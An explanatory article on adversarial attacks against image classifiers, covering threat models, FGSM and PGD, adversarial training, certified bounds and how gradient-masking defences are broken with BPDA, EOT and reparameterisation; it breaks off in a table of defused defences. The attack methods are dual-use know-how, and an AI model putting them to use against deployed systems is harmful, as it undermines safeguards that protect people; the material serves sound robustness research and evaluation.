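# Why robustness to white-box gradient attacks can give false confidence against provable, black-box and physical attacks

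## Adversarial examples, threat models and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most current ones are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers in those layers, using many labelled pictures. These networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can usually fool an undefended one with a change too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly.

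Adversarial training, the best known of many proposed defences, attacks the model during training so that it learns from the altered pictures. Training and later testing commonly use the same kind of attacker, one who has the model's weights, follows the gradient and may change each pixel only slightly. The value of a good result against this attacker depends on what the attacker may do, how the attack runs and what the robustness score measures.

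In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They moved every colour value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The change was invisible to the eye, but a network called GoogLeNet, which had classified the original as a panda, classified the altered image as a gibbon (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Random noise of the same size would in many cases have had almost no effect, because its ups and downs cancel out. The attack worked because the attacker had used the network itself to compute which values to raise and which to lower.

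### Threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper counts the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say which observation would prove the defence wrong.

The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Sometimes one kind of error matters more than another. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about the reverse.

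A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and works from the model's outputs, or from a substitute model trained to resemble it. Some black-box attackers see the probability the model gives each label, while others see only the final label, and many can make only a limited number of queries. White-box testing is the most common kind because it permits the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). It also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works.

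Carlini and colleagues add that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the other way around. This holds for what an attacker could achieve in principle, since anyone who has the weights can ignore them. But robustness to a particular white-box algorithm doesn't guarantee robustness to black-box attacks, because the algorithm may fail on a model where a cruder search succeeds.

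The perturbation set, which contains every change to an input that the threat model allows, defines the attacker's capabilities. For images, researchers usually choose a distance measure and a limit ε, and the attacker may produce any image within distance ε of the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) names three distance measures in wide use. Suppose an attacker changes a three-pixel grey image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), where 0 is black and 1 is white. The differences are 0.1, 0 and −0.2.

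- The L0 norm counts the changed pixels. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Here it is √(0.01 + 0 + 0.04), or about 0.22.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single difference. Here it is 0.2.

Had the attacker produced (0.4, 0.7, 0.7) instead, all three pixels would have moved by 0.2. The L-infinity distance would still be 0.2, while L0 would rise to 3 and L2 to about 0.35. An L-infinity limit therefore caps how far each pixel can move but not how many pixels change. Most work on adversarial training uses this norm. The limit has to be small to be meaningful, because an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

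None of these norms measures similarity as people see it. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance in all three, though a viewer would hardly notice. Carlini and colleagues call threat models of this type "highly limited" but defend them because their exact definition makes progress measurable, and because a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. They add that robustness within an Lp limit does not imply robustness in more realistic settings. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, treats attack success rates as meaningful only under a defined threat model and not comparable across threat models.

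### Attacks that follow the gradient

A white-box attacker can calculate which pixels to change. The loss function used in training, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a model with weights θ does on a picture x whose true label is y. The loss is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could vary. Training uses the slopes with respect to the weights to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the pixels. This list, called the input gradient, shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes the input gradient in one pass back through the network. An attack that searches using only this information is a first-order attack.

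The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It moves every pixel by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Suppose the input gradient at the three-pixel picture (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) is (3, −1, −0.5), and ε is 0.1. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs (+, −, −) and moves each pixel by 0.1 in that direction, which produces (0.3, 0.4, 0.8). If the loss were linear in the pixels, it would rise by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.45, and no other change within the limit would raise it more. A targeted attack uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

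Invisible changes to a picture can have large effects because many small shifts add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can shift the output by up to ε · m · n. For a fixed ε, this total grows with the number of inputs, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to share this weakness. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM pictures at ε = 0.25.

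FGSM is exact for simple linear classifiers such as logistic regression. In a deep network the loss surface is curved, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss a full step away. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest or most damaging change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking many small steps and measuring the slope afresh at each one:

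xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is projection, which returns the picture to the perturbation set. Under an L-infinity limit, projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the set, and an attacker with more time can restart it from other points and keep the best result. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the limit in 30 steps. They regard PGD as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone.

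### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues were already training on adversarial examples in 2014. They mixed ordinary pictures with FGSM pictures, made afresh as the weights changed, and the error rate on FGSM attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea into a general form. With S for the perturbation set and δ for a single perturbation in it, they look for the weights that solve

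min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The expression in brackets, the inner maximisation, is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that raises the loss most for given weights. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under the worst change. If the inner maximum were close to zero for every picture, no permitted attack could succeed, whatever method the attacker used.

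Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so PGD approximates it. In each round, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of pictures against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Danskin's theorem would justify this procedure if the loss were smooth and the attack found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds, and rely instead on the observation that the loss falls steadily in practice.

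PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because it returns the loss at only one point in the perturbation set. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) uses this to distinguish adversarial training, which minimises a lower bound, from certified training, which minimises an upper bound. A low value of the upper bound guarantees that the worst-case loss is also low. A low loss in adversarial training may mean that the worst case has improved, or only that the attack no longer finds the worst-case perturbation.

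### Two bounds on robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set. It is harder to measure than ordinary accuracy, which can be estimated from a few thousand images, because random trials are a poor way to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion times. In practice, researchers use attacks to find an upper bound on robust accuracy and proofs to find a lower bound.

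If an attack changes the model's answer on a picture, that picture does not count towards robust accuracy. If the attack fails, the picture may be safe, or a better attack may still break it, so the share of pictures that survive is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the set changes the model's answer on a given picture. The share of pictures that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate is a lower bound, because the verifier, the program that searches for proofs, may fail to find one for a picture that is safe.

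In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 pictures, a model classifies 870 correctly. PGD makes the model misclassify 370 of these. A verifier then proves 310 of the remaining 500 safe.

| Pictures | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 130 | Not robust |
| Right at first, wrong after PGD | 370 | Not robust |
| Right after PGD, with a certificate | 310 | Robust |
| Right after PGD, without a certificate | 190 | Unknown |

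The true robust accuracy lies between 31% and 50%. A paper that used only PGD would report 50%, counting the 190 undecided pictures as safe. If a second attack breaks 60 of them, the upper bound falls to 44%, even though the model has not changed. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to combine attacks picture by picture, counting a picture as broken if any attack succeeds, instead of reporting the average for the single best attack.

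Published figures show the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. It classified 87.3% of the unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. The thirteen extra steps therefore lowered measured accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. Each of the three figures under attack is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the strongest attack possible within ε.

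Lower bounds also rise as verifiers improve, so a low certified figure can reflect the verifier's limits as much as the model's. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, three earlier verifiers certified 38.0%, 47.5% and 49.0% of the pictures, while the paper's own verifier certified 54.5%. The upper bound from attacks was 65.0%, so about a tenth of the pictures remained undecided. For an MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the bounds were much closer, at 75.5% and 76.5%. Proofs under an L2 limit have been harder to obtain. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tighter method raised verified accuracy under that limit on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by 17% to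 57.5%.

On small networks, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can close completely. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found either an adversarial example or a certificate for every MNIST test image on one network at ε = 0.1. The network's robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%, whereas PGD alone would have put it at 95.89%. For a network of the same design adversarially trained with PGD, the search reached its time limit on some images before finding either, so robust accuracy could only be placed between 92.79% and 95.79%.

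Even an exact result of this kind holds only for specific pictures and a specific perturbation set. Carlini and colleagues observe that a proof about the test pictures guarantees nothing about the next picture the model receives, which is the one its users care about.

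## The argument that resisting gradient attacks is enough

Exact robust accuracy can be computed only for small networks, so anyone who relies on a larger one has to decide how strongly a failed attack suggests that the network is robust. Mądry and colleagues argued that a failed PGD attack is good evidence of robustness, and many later papers repeat their argument.

### Why PGD might stand for all gradient attacks

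The inner maximisation is difficult because a deep network's loss has many separate peaks over the perturbation set, and an attack that only climbs can stop at any of them. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. They started from 100,000 random points around each image and continued until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

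The runs' end points were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss surface therefore seems to have many distinct peaks of similar height. The paper compares this with the common belief that many different settings of a network's weights give similarly low training losses, so it matters little which one training finds.

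From these results Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only input gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD does. If they are right, a defender can test against PGD instead of every variant with a different step rule or starting point. They also argued that, because researchers solve most optimisation problems in machine learning with first-order methods, resistance to such methods covers the tools an attacker is most likely to use.

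They also compared defending a neural network to cryptography. Cryptographers commonly assume that an attacker can do only a polynomial amount of computation, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Similarly, a defender of a neural network might aim for security against every attacker limited to first-order information.

The networks trained on this principle did well. The table gives their accuracy under the most damaging version of each attack that the paper reports. In the transfer attacks, the attacker computed the altered pictures on a substitute network, then ran the defended network on them.

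| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| White-box PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 93.9% | 46.8% |
| Transfer from a substitute network | 95.4% | 64.2% |

The accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of the same design fell from 95.2% to 3.5% under the same PGD attack, so adversarial training made a large difference. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack the networks.

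Later tests mostly supported their claims about PGD's strength as an attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences and judged that this one did not work by spoiling the attacker's gradients. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, found that a gradient-free search added almost nothing to PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, ran PGD on twelve published robust models and compared the results with those of RobustBench, a public ranking that uses a combination of attacks that needs more computation. PGD came within 1% of the RobustBench figure on four of the five ImageNet models, within 3% on CIFAR-10 and within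 7% on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that plain PGD is a strong attack, but both figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and their agreement doesn't show how close either is to it.

### What the argument leaves open

In the original paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote that their experiments did not rule out isolated peaks with much higher loss, but suggested that such peaks are hard to find with first-order methods. They presented the claim about all first-order attacks as a conjecture. They also chose the perturbation set themselves, and called broader measures of visual similarity an important direction for future work. Elsewhere in the paper they were less cautious, and expected a network that resists PGD to resist "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches".

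The paper's own MNIST results also weaken the evidence that the loss peaks are equally high. With 40 steps, PGD reduced accuracy to 93.2% from one random start and to 90.4% from twenty. So on roughly 280 of the 10,000 test pictures, the single run found no adversarial example but another run of the same attack did. Small differences in final loss can determine whether a picture near the boundary between two labels counts as safe.

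The comparison with cryptography is weaker than it looks. Cryptography assumes a limit on the attacker's computing time, which applies whatever method he uses, but a limit to first-order information restricts only his method, and nothing forces him to keep to it. With the same computer, he can search at random, query the model, or use an exact solver. The paper's reply is that researchers don't yet understand the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems well enough to set a limit on computing time, and that gradient methods are the best ones known. That is reasonable as long as the gradient remains a good guide for the attacker. Training against a gradient attack may make it a worse guide, because the training rewards any network on which the attack fails, whatever the reason for the failure.

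Readers tend to draw three conclusions from results like those in the table, and each goes further than the experiments:

- PGD found no adversarial example, so none exists.
- A black-box attacker knows less than a white-box attacker, so a model that survives white-box attacks will survive black-box ones.
- The model is safe within the perturbation set, so it is safe in use.

### When PGD finds nothing

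Papers often infer from PGD's failure to find an adversarial example that none exists. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, says Mądry's group held that the local maxima PGD finds are similar in value to the global maximum, but their paper does not claim this. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes them as arguing that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation within the threat model. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) states that about 40 steps of PGD closely approximate the worst L-infinity perturbation. All three drop the qualifier "among first-order attacks".

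Suppose PGD can reach a much higher peak only from starting points in a region that fills one ten-thousandth of the perturbation set. The experiment's 100,000 random starts would almost certainly find it. If the region fills one millionth of the set, the chance that every start misses it is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. The experiment therefore limits how large such a region can be, but doesn't rule out a higher peak. The perturbation set has plenty of room for one, since an MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and setting each to its highest or lowest permitted value already gives 2^784 different pictures, or about 10^236. An attacker who uses another kind of search need not begin at a random point, so a region that random starts rarely hit may be easy to reach.

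More steps don't necessarily help. In the simplest form of PGD, with a fixed step size, the next point depends only on the current one, so an attack that returns to a point it has already visited will repeat the same loop forever. Doldo and colleagues stopped runs early when they detected a loop, with no change in the measured accuracy. On one ImageNet model, half of the unsuccessful runs ended within 82 steps. In those runs, most of the standard 1,000 steps would have repeated earlier points. A loop proves that this run of PGD will never succeed, but an adversarial example could still exist in the parts of the perturbation set that the run did not visit.

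A smooth, repeatable attack is also weak evidence of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. In a simulation with two-layer networks and two-dimensional inputs, *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) found that PGD escaped a poor region in a few steps when the inputs were small in scale, but needed many when they were larger. Both studies are small and don't overturn the findings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they suggest that regular behaviour in one setting is a poor basis for a general rule.

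### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues named the possible error and gave a formula for it. R(θ) is the true worst-case loss of a model with weights θ, which is the inner maximum averaged over all pictures.

An attack f takes each picture x and returns an altered picture f(x) within the perturbation set S. The loss that an evaluator measures with this attack is

R(θ, f) = average over pictures x with labels y of L(θ, f(x), y)

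The model's obscurity to the attack is the difference between the two:

Obscurity(θ, f) = R(θ) − R(θ, f)

Obscurity can't be negative, because f(x) is one of the pictures over which R(θ) takes the maximum. It is zero when the attack finds the worst permitted change to every picture, and large when the model has many adversarial examples that the attack misses. It is defined for a particular attack, so a model may have high obscurity to PGD and low obscurity to another attack.

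A hypothetical model sorts pictures into two classes and is tested on four pictures. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label. When the loss on a picture exceeds about 0.69, that probability is below one half, so the model classifies the picture wrongly.

| Picture | True worst-case loss | Loss found by PGD | Loss found by a second attack |
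|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.975 | 1.0 |

The model's obscurity to PGD is 1.5 − 0.975 = 0.525, all of it from picture C. The model still classifies three of the four pictures correctly under PGD, so the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 75%, but the true value is 50%.

In practice the true losses are unknown, but a second attack can show that obscurity exists. Averaging the higher of the two attacks' losses for each picture gives 1.3, so the obscurity to PGD is at least 1.3 − 0.975 = 0.325. Comparing only the two attacks' average losses would have given a lower bound of only 0.025. A certificate gives an upper bound. If a verifier proves that the average worst-case loss is at most 1.6, the obscurity to PGD is at most 1.6 − 0.975 = 0.625.

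Testing more pictures would not have helped. The average loss on ordinary test pictures is an unbiased estimate, so its error tends to shrink as the test set grows. The loss that PGD finds is never higher than the true worst case, so its errors don't cancel out across pictures. A million pictures would give a very precise average of the losses PGD finds, but the gap between that average and the true worst case would remain.

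### When less knowledge makes a stronger attack

No black-box attack can beat the best possible white-box attack, which is why Athalye and colleagues call the black-box threat model a strict subset of the white-box one. But nobody knows the best white-box attack, and the one an evaluator runs can do worse than an attack that doesn't use the model's weights.

In the appendix to the original PGD paper, Mądry and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network they trained with FGSM instead of PGD. FGSM computed on the network itself left accuracy at 95.1%, higher than the 90.3% on unaltered pictures. FGSM pictures computed on an undefended network of the same design, which an attacker could make without the defended network's weights, lowered accuracy to 53.7%. White-box PGD lowered it to 0.0%. According to the paper, FGSM produces a very restricted set of altered pictures, and the network had overfitted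 to them. A defender who tested only with white-box FGSM would have thought this network almost perfectly robust.

Against the networks trained with PGD, transfer attacks were weaker than white-box PGD. They left 64.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified, compared with 45.8% for white-box PGD. This supports the belief that black-box attackers are weaker, but only for transfer attacks, the one kind of black-box attack the paper tested. Those attacks still follow a gradient, that of a substitute network. None of the tests queried the defended network and used its answers to guide the search. As Uesato and colleagues point out, the success of a transfer attack depends heavily on how similar the substitute is to the target, so a failed transfer may only mean that the attacker chose the wrong substitute.

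A black-box attack helps the defender check the white-box result, even if every real attacker would have the weights. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to compare gradient-free and gradient-based attacks on each picture. The gradient-free attack should almost never succeed where the gradient-based one fails. If it often does, the gradients are probably misleading, which makes the white-box robustness score too high.

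### Safe within the limit, safe in use

Even a model that does not rely on obscurity is robust only to the set of input changes its designers chose, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that set.

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their MNIST network with PGD under an L2 limit, although they had trained it under an L-infinity limit of 0.3. They reported quite good accuracy even at an L2 distance of 4.5. That distance is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white (√20 is about 4.47), whereas the L-infinity limit doesn't allow even one such change. The result is encouraging, but using it as evidence of safety depends on two of the doubtful conclusions. It requires inferring safety from PGD's failure, and for a kind of perturbation the network was not trained to resist.

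The paper's inspection of similar MNIST networks gives a reason for caution, because the defence they learned was fitted to the limit used in training. The trained networks used only three of the 32 filters in the first layer, and each of these acted as a threshold that turned faint pixels to zero. This removes any change that leaves a pixel below the threshold, which works well when no pixel may change by more than 0.3, but a change large enough to carry a pixel over the threshold gets through. Athalye and colleagues likewise noted that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures.

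Outside the laboratory, the attacker may not be able to edit pixels. Carlini and colleagues observe that most research assumes, often implicitly, that the attacker has direct access to the model's input. Someone who wants to fool a camera might instead cover a small area of an object with strong colours, or change the lighting of the whole scene. Such changes can alter every affected pixel by far more than ε and still leave the object easy for a person to recognise.

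Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated limits, so it would be unfair to count an attack of this kind as a refutation. An attack that goes beyond those limits is still worth publishing, because it shows that the defence may be of limited use in practice. The error then lies with whoever bought or installed the model believing that the stated limits covered the real danger.

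### Which attacks test which conclusion

Provable, black-box and physical attacks differ from PGD in separate ways, so each tests a different conclusion.

| Attack | How it differs from PGD | Conclusion it tests | What a success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable | Covers the same perturbation set exhaustively, with full knowledge of the model | PGD found nothing, so nothing is there | PGD missed an adversarial example |
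| Black-box | Searches the same perturbation set without the model's gradients | Less knowledge means a weaker attack | This gradient attack was not the best available |
| Physical | Changes objects, light or signals instead of stored pixels | Safe within the set means safe in use | The set leaves out changes that an attacker can make |

The comparison works only if the rest of the test stays the same. If a black-box attack uses a larger ε than PGD, its success reveals little about the value of gradients, because the larger ε may explain it. A black-box attack with the same ε also tests the first conclusion, since any image on which it fools the model after PGD has failed gives an adversarial example that PGD did not find.

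Physical attacks are easy to misread, because attackers often compute them with white-box gradients. The usual difficulty is that an object looks different from each distance and angle, so a pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next. Expectation over transformation, a technique that Athalye and colleagues also used against defences that alter their inputs at random, deals with this by averaging. If t is a random change of view drawn from a set T, and F is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

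∇ₓ E over t in T of [ F(t(x)) ] = E over t in T of [ ∇ₓ F(t(x)) ]

At each step the attacker samples several views, computes a gradient for each and updates the pattern using their average. This is still a first-order attack. If it fools a network that resists PGD within ε, the reason may be only that it is allowed a wider range of changes, which would not contradict the conjecture about first-order attacks within ε.

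### Over-confident people and over-confident predictions

So far, over-confidence has meant people reading too much into a robustness score. Researchers also call a classifier over-confident when it assigns high confidence to wrong predictions. Its confidence for each picture is usually the probability it gives its chosen label.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) studied this second kind in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They define over-confidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, and under-confidence as the average of one minus the confidence on correct predictions. A model that gives 90% confidence to half of its mistakes and 50% to the rest has an over-confidence of 0.7. They paired each of 71 robust models from RobustBench with a model of the same design that had no adversarial training, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

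The robust models were consistently less over-confident, even on unaltered pictures. Under PGD, their confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right. One measure of this is the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one large CIFAR-10 design under PGD, it was 0.96 for an adversarially trained version and 0.28 with ordinary training, which means the ordinary model was usually more confident when it was wrong.

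These are real benefits, but they don't show whether the robustness score is right. If a model gives a wrong label to a picture that PGD failed to break, the evaluator has still counted that picture as safe, even if the model's confidence in the label is only 55%.

Grabinski and colleagues also tested the models against Squares, a black-box attack not used in training. It makes random changes within the permitted limit until the label changes. On the same CIFAR-10 design, the measure of warning was 0.91 for the ordinary model and 0.98 for the robust one, so the robust model lost most of the advantage it had under PGD. On both CIFAR datasets, the ordinary models were at least as accurate as the robust models under Squares. They conclude that adversarially trained models overfit to the kind of attack used in their training.

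In the paper's ImageNet results, however, adversarial training clearly helped against Squares, an attack that uses no gradients. At ε = 4/255, the ordinary model was 11.5% accurate, while the five adversarially trained models were between 42.3% and 61.3% accurate. The paper warns against generalising from so few ImageNet models, but the difference is too large to ignore. The claim that robust models do no better on unseen attacks therefore holds at most for the CIFAR models in the study.

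## Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help an attacker find them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective and later turns out to be broken. Such a model has high obscurity to PGD because its worst-case loss is much higher than the loss PGD finds.

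PGD also finds a low loss on a robust model, so we can't tell from its result whether a model is robust or only masks its gradients. Every other search also fails on a robust model, but a model that only masks its gradients will fail against an attacker who finds the right direction by other means. The attacker can do this by repairing the gradient and running the attack again, or by searching without gradients.

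Some models learn to mask their gradients during training, like the FGSM-trained network that looked almost perfectly robust until PGD broke it. In other cases, the designer adds a component that inevitably spoils the gradient, intentionally or not. Athalye and colleagues call this special case of gradient masking "obfuscated gradients".

### Multiplying the logits by 100

A very simple change to a network can hide its gradient completely. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

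pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model outputs the label with the highest logit. Multiplying all the logits by 100 keeps their order, so the model gives the same label to every picture as before, altered or not. Its adversarial examples and robust accuracy therefore stay the same.

Suppose there are two labels, and the margin m is the true label's logit minus the wrong label's logit. The probability of the wrong label is 1 / (1 + exp(m)). The usual training loss is called cross-entropy, and its input gradient is

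∇ₓL = −p_wrong · ∇ₓm

The gradient therefore shrinks as the probability of the wrong label falls. The three-pixel picture (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) again serves as an example, with ε = 0.1. Its margin is 2, and the margin's slopes with respect to the pixels are −12, 6 and 4 throughout the perturbation set.

| Quantity | Original network | Logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 200 |
| Probability of the wrong label | 0.119 | about exp(−200), or 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |
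| The same probability in 32-bit arithmetic | 0.119 | 0 |
| Gradient of cross-entropy | (1.43, −0.72, −0.48) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Gradient of the negative margin | (12, −6, −4) | (1200, −600, −400) |

The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds exp(−200) to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a PGD run that starts at the original picture stays there. A random start would help only if it brought the original margin down to about 1. That could happen with three pixels, but random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out.

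The attacker can instead lower the margin directly, which bypasses the softmax. The scaled network's margin gradient is 100 times larger but has the same signs, so PGD takes the same steps on both networks. It moves the picture to (0.3, 0.4, 0.8), which lowers the original margin by 0.1 × (12 + 6 + 4) = 2.2, from 2 to −0.2. On the scaled network, the margin falls from 200 to −20. Both networks now choose the wrong label, the scaled one with almost complete confidence. PGD on cross-entropy would have given a loss of zero for the scaled network, whereas the true worst-case loss is about 20.

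Uesato and colleagues point out that sharpening a model's softmax can spoil its gradient without removing any adversarial examples. They used a margin loss in their own attacks, partly because logits respond more linearly than probabilities do to changes in the image.

### Three kinds of spoiled gradient and their remedies

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, and give a remedy for each.

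Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. They can result from numerical instability, as in the scaled network, or from an operation with no useful slope. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it, pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture through the real defence on the forward pass, but replaces the troublesome component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a preprocessor g changes pictures only slightly, the attacker can treat it as though it left them unchanged. With F for the classifier's loss, this gives

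∇ₓ F(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ F(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

In the rounding example, suppose the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. The attacker raises the pixel from 0.52 in steps of 0.01. After four steps it is at 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the classifier receives a different value. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on the forward pass as well made the attack far weaker or useless.

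Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random changes to the picture or the network each time they run. A gradient computed from one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. Attackers can address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which they also use for changes of viewpoint, by averaging the gradient over the defence's random choices. The average becomes more reliable with more draws. If a pixel's true slope is 1 and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10, a single draw gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 62%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%.

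Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations, typically in defences that clean an image by running a neural network over it many times. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so a hundred steps that each halve the gradient shrink it to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size, while a hundred that each increase it by half multiply it by about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Here the attacker can use reparameterisation. Suppose the cleaning procedure g moves every picture to the nearest one that some image generator can produce. The attacker then searches only among the generator's pictures, by writing x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z), and adjusting z. A perfect cleaning procedure would leave these pictures unchanged, so the attacker never has to differentiate through it.

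### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these remedies on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for robustness to white-box attackers without proof, although one of the methods, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, was not intended as a defence. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, each within the threat model its designers had chosen.

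| Defence | What spoiled the gradient | How the attackers got round it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Step functions | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Non-differentiable and random image processing | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Search for nearest neighbours | Adversarial examples with high confidence | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random removal of neurons | EOT | 0% |
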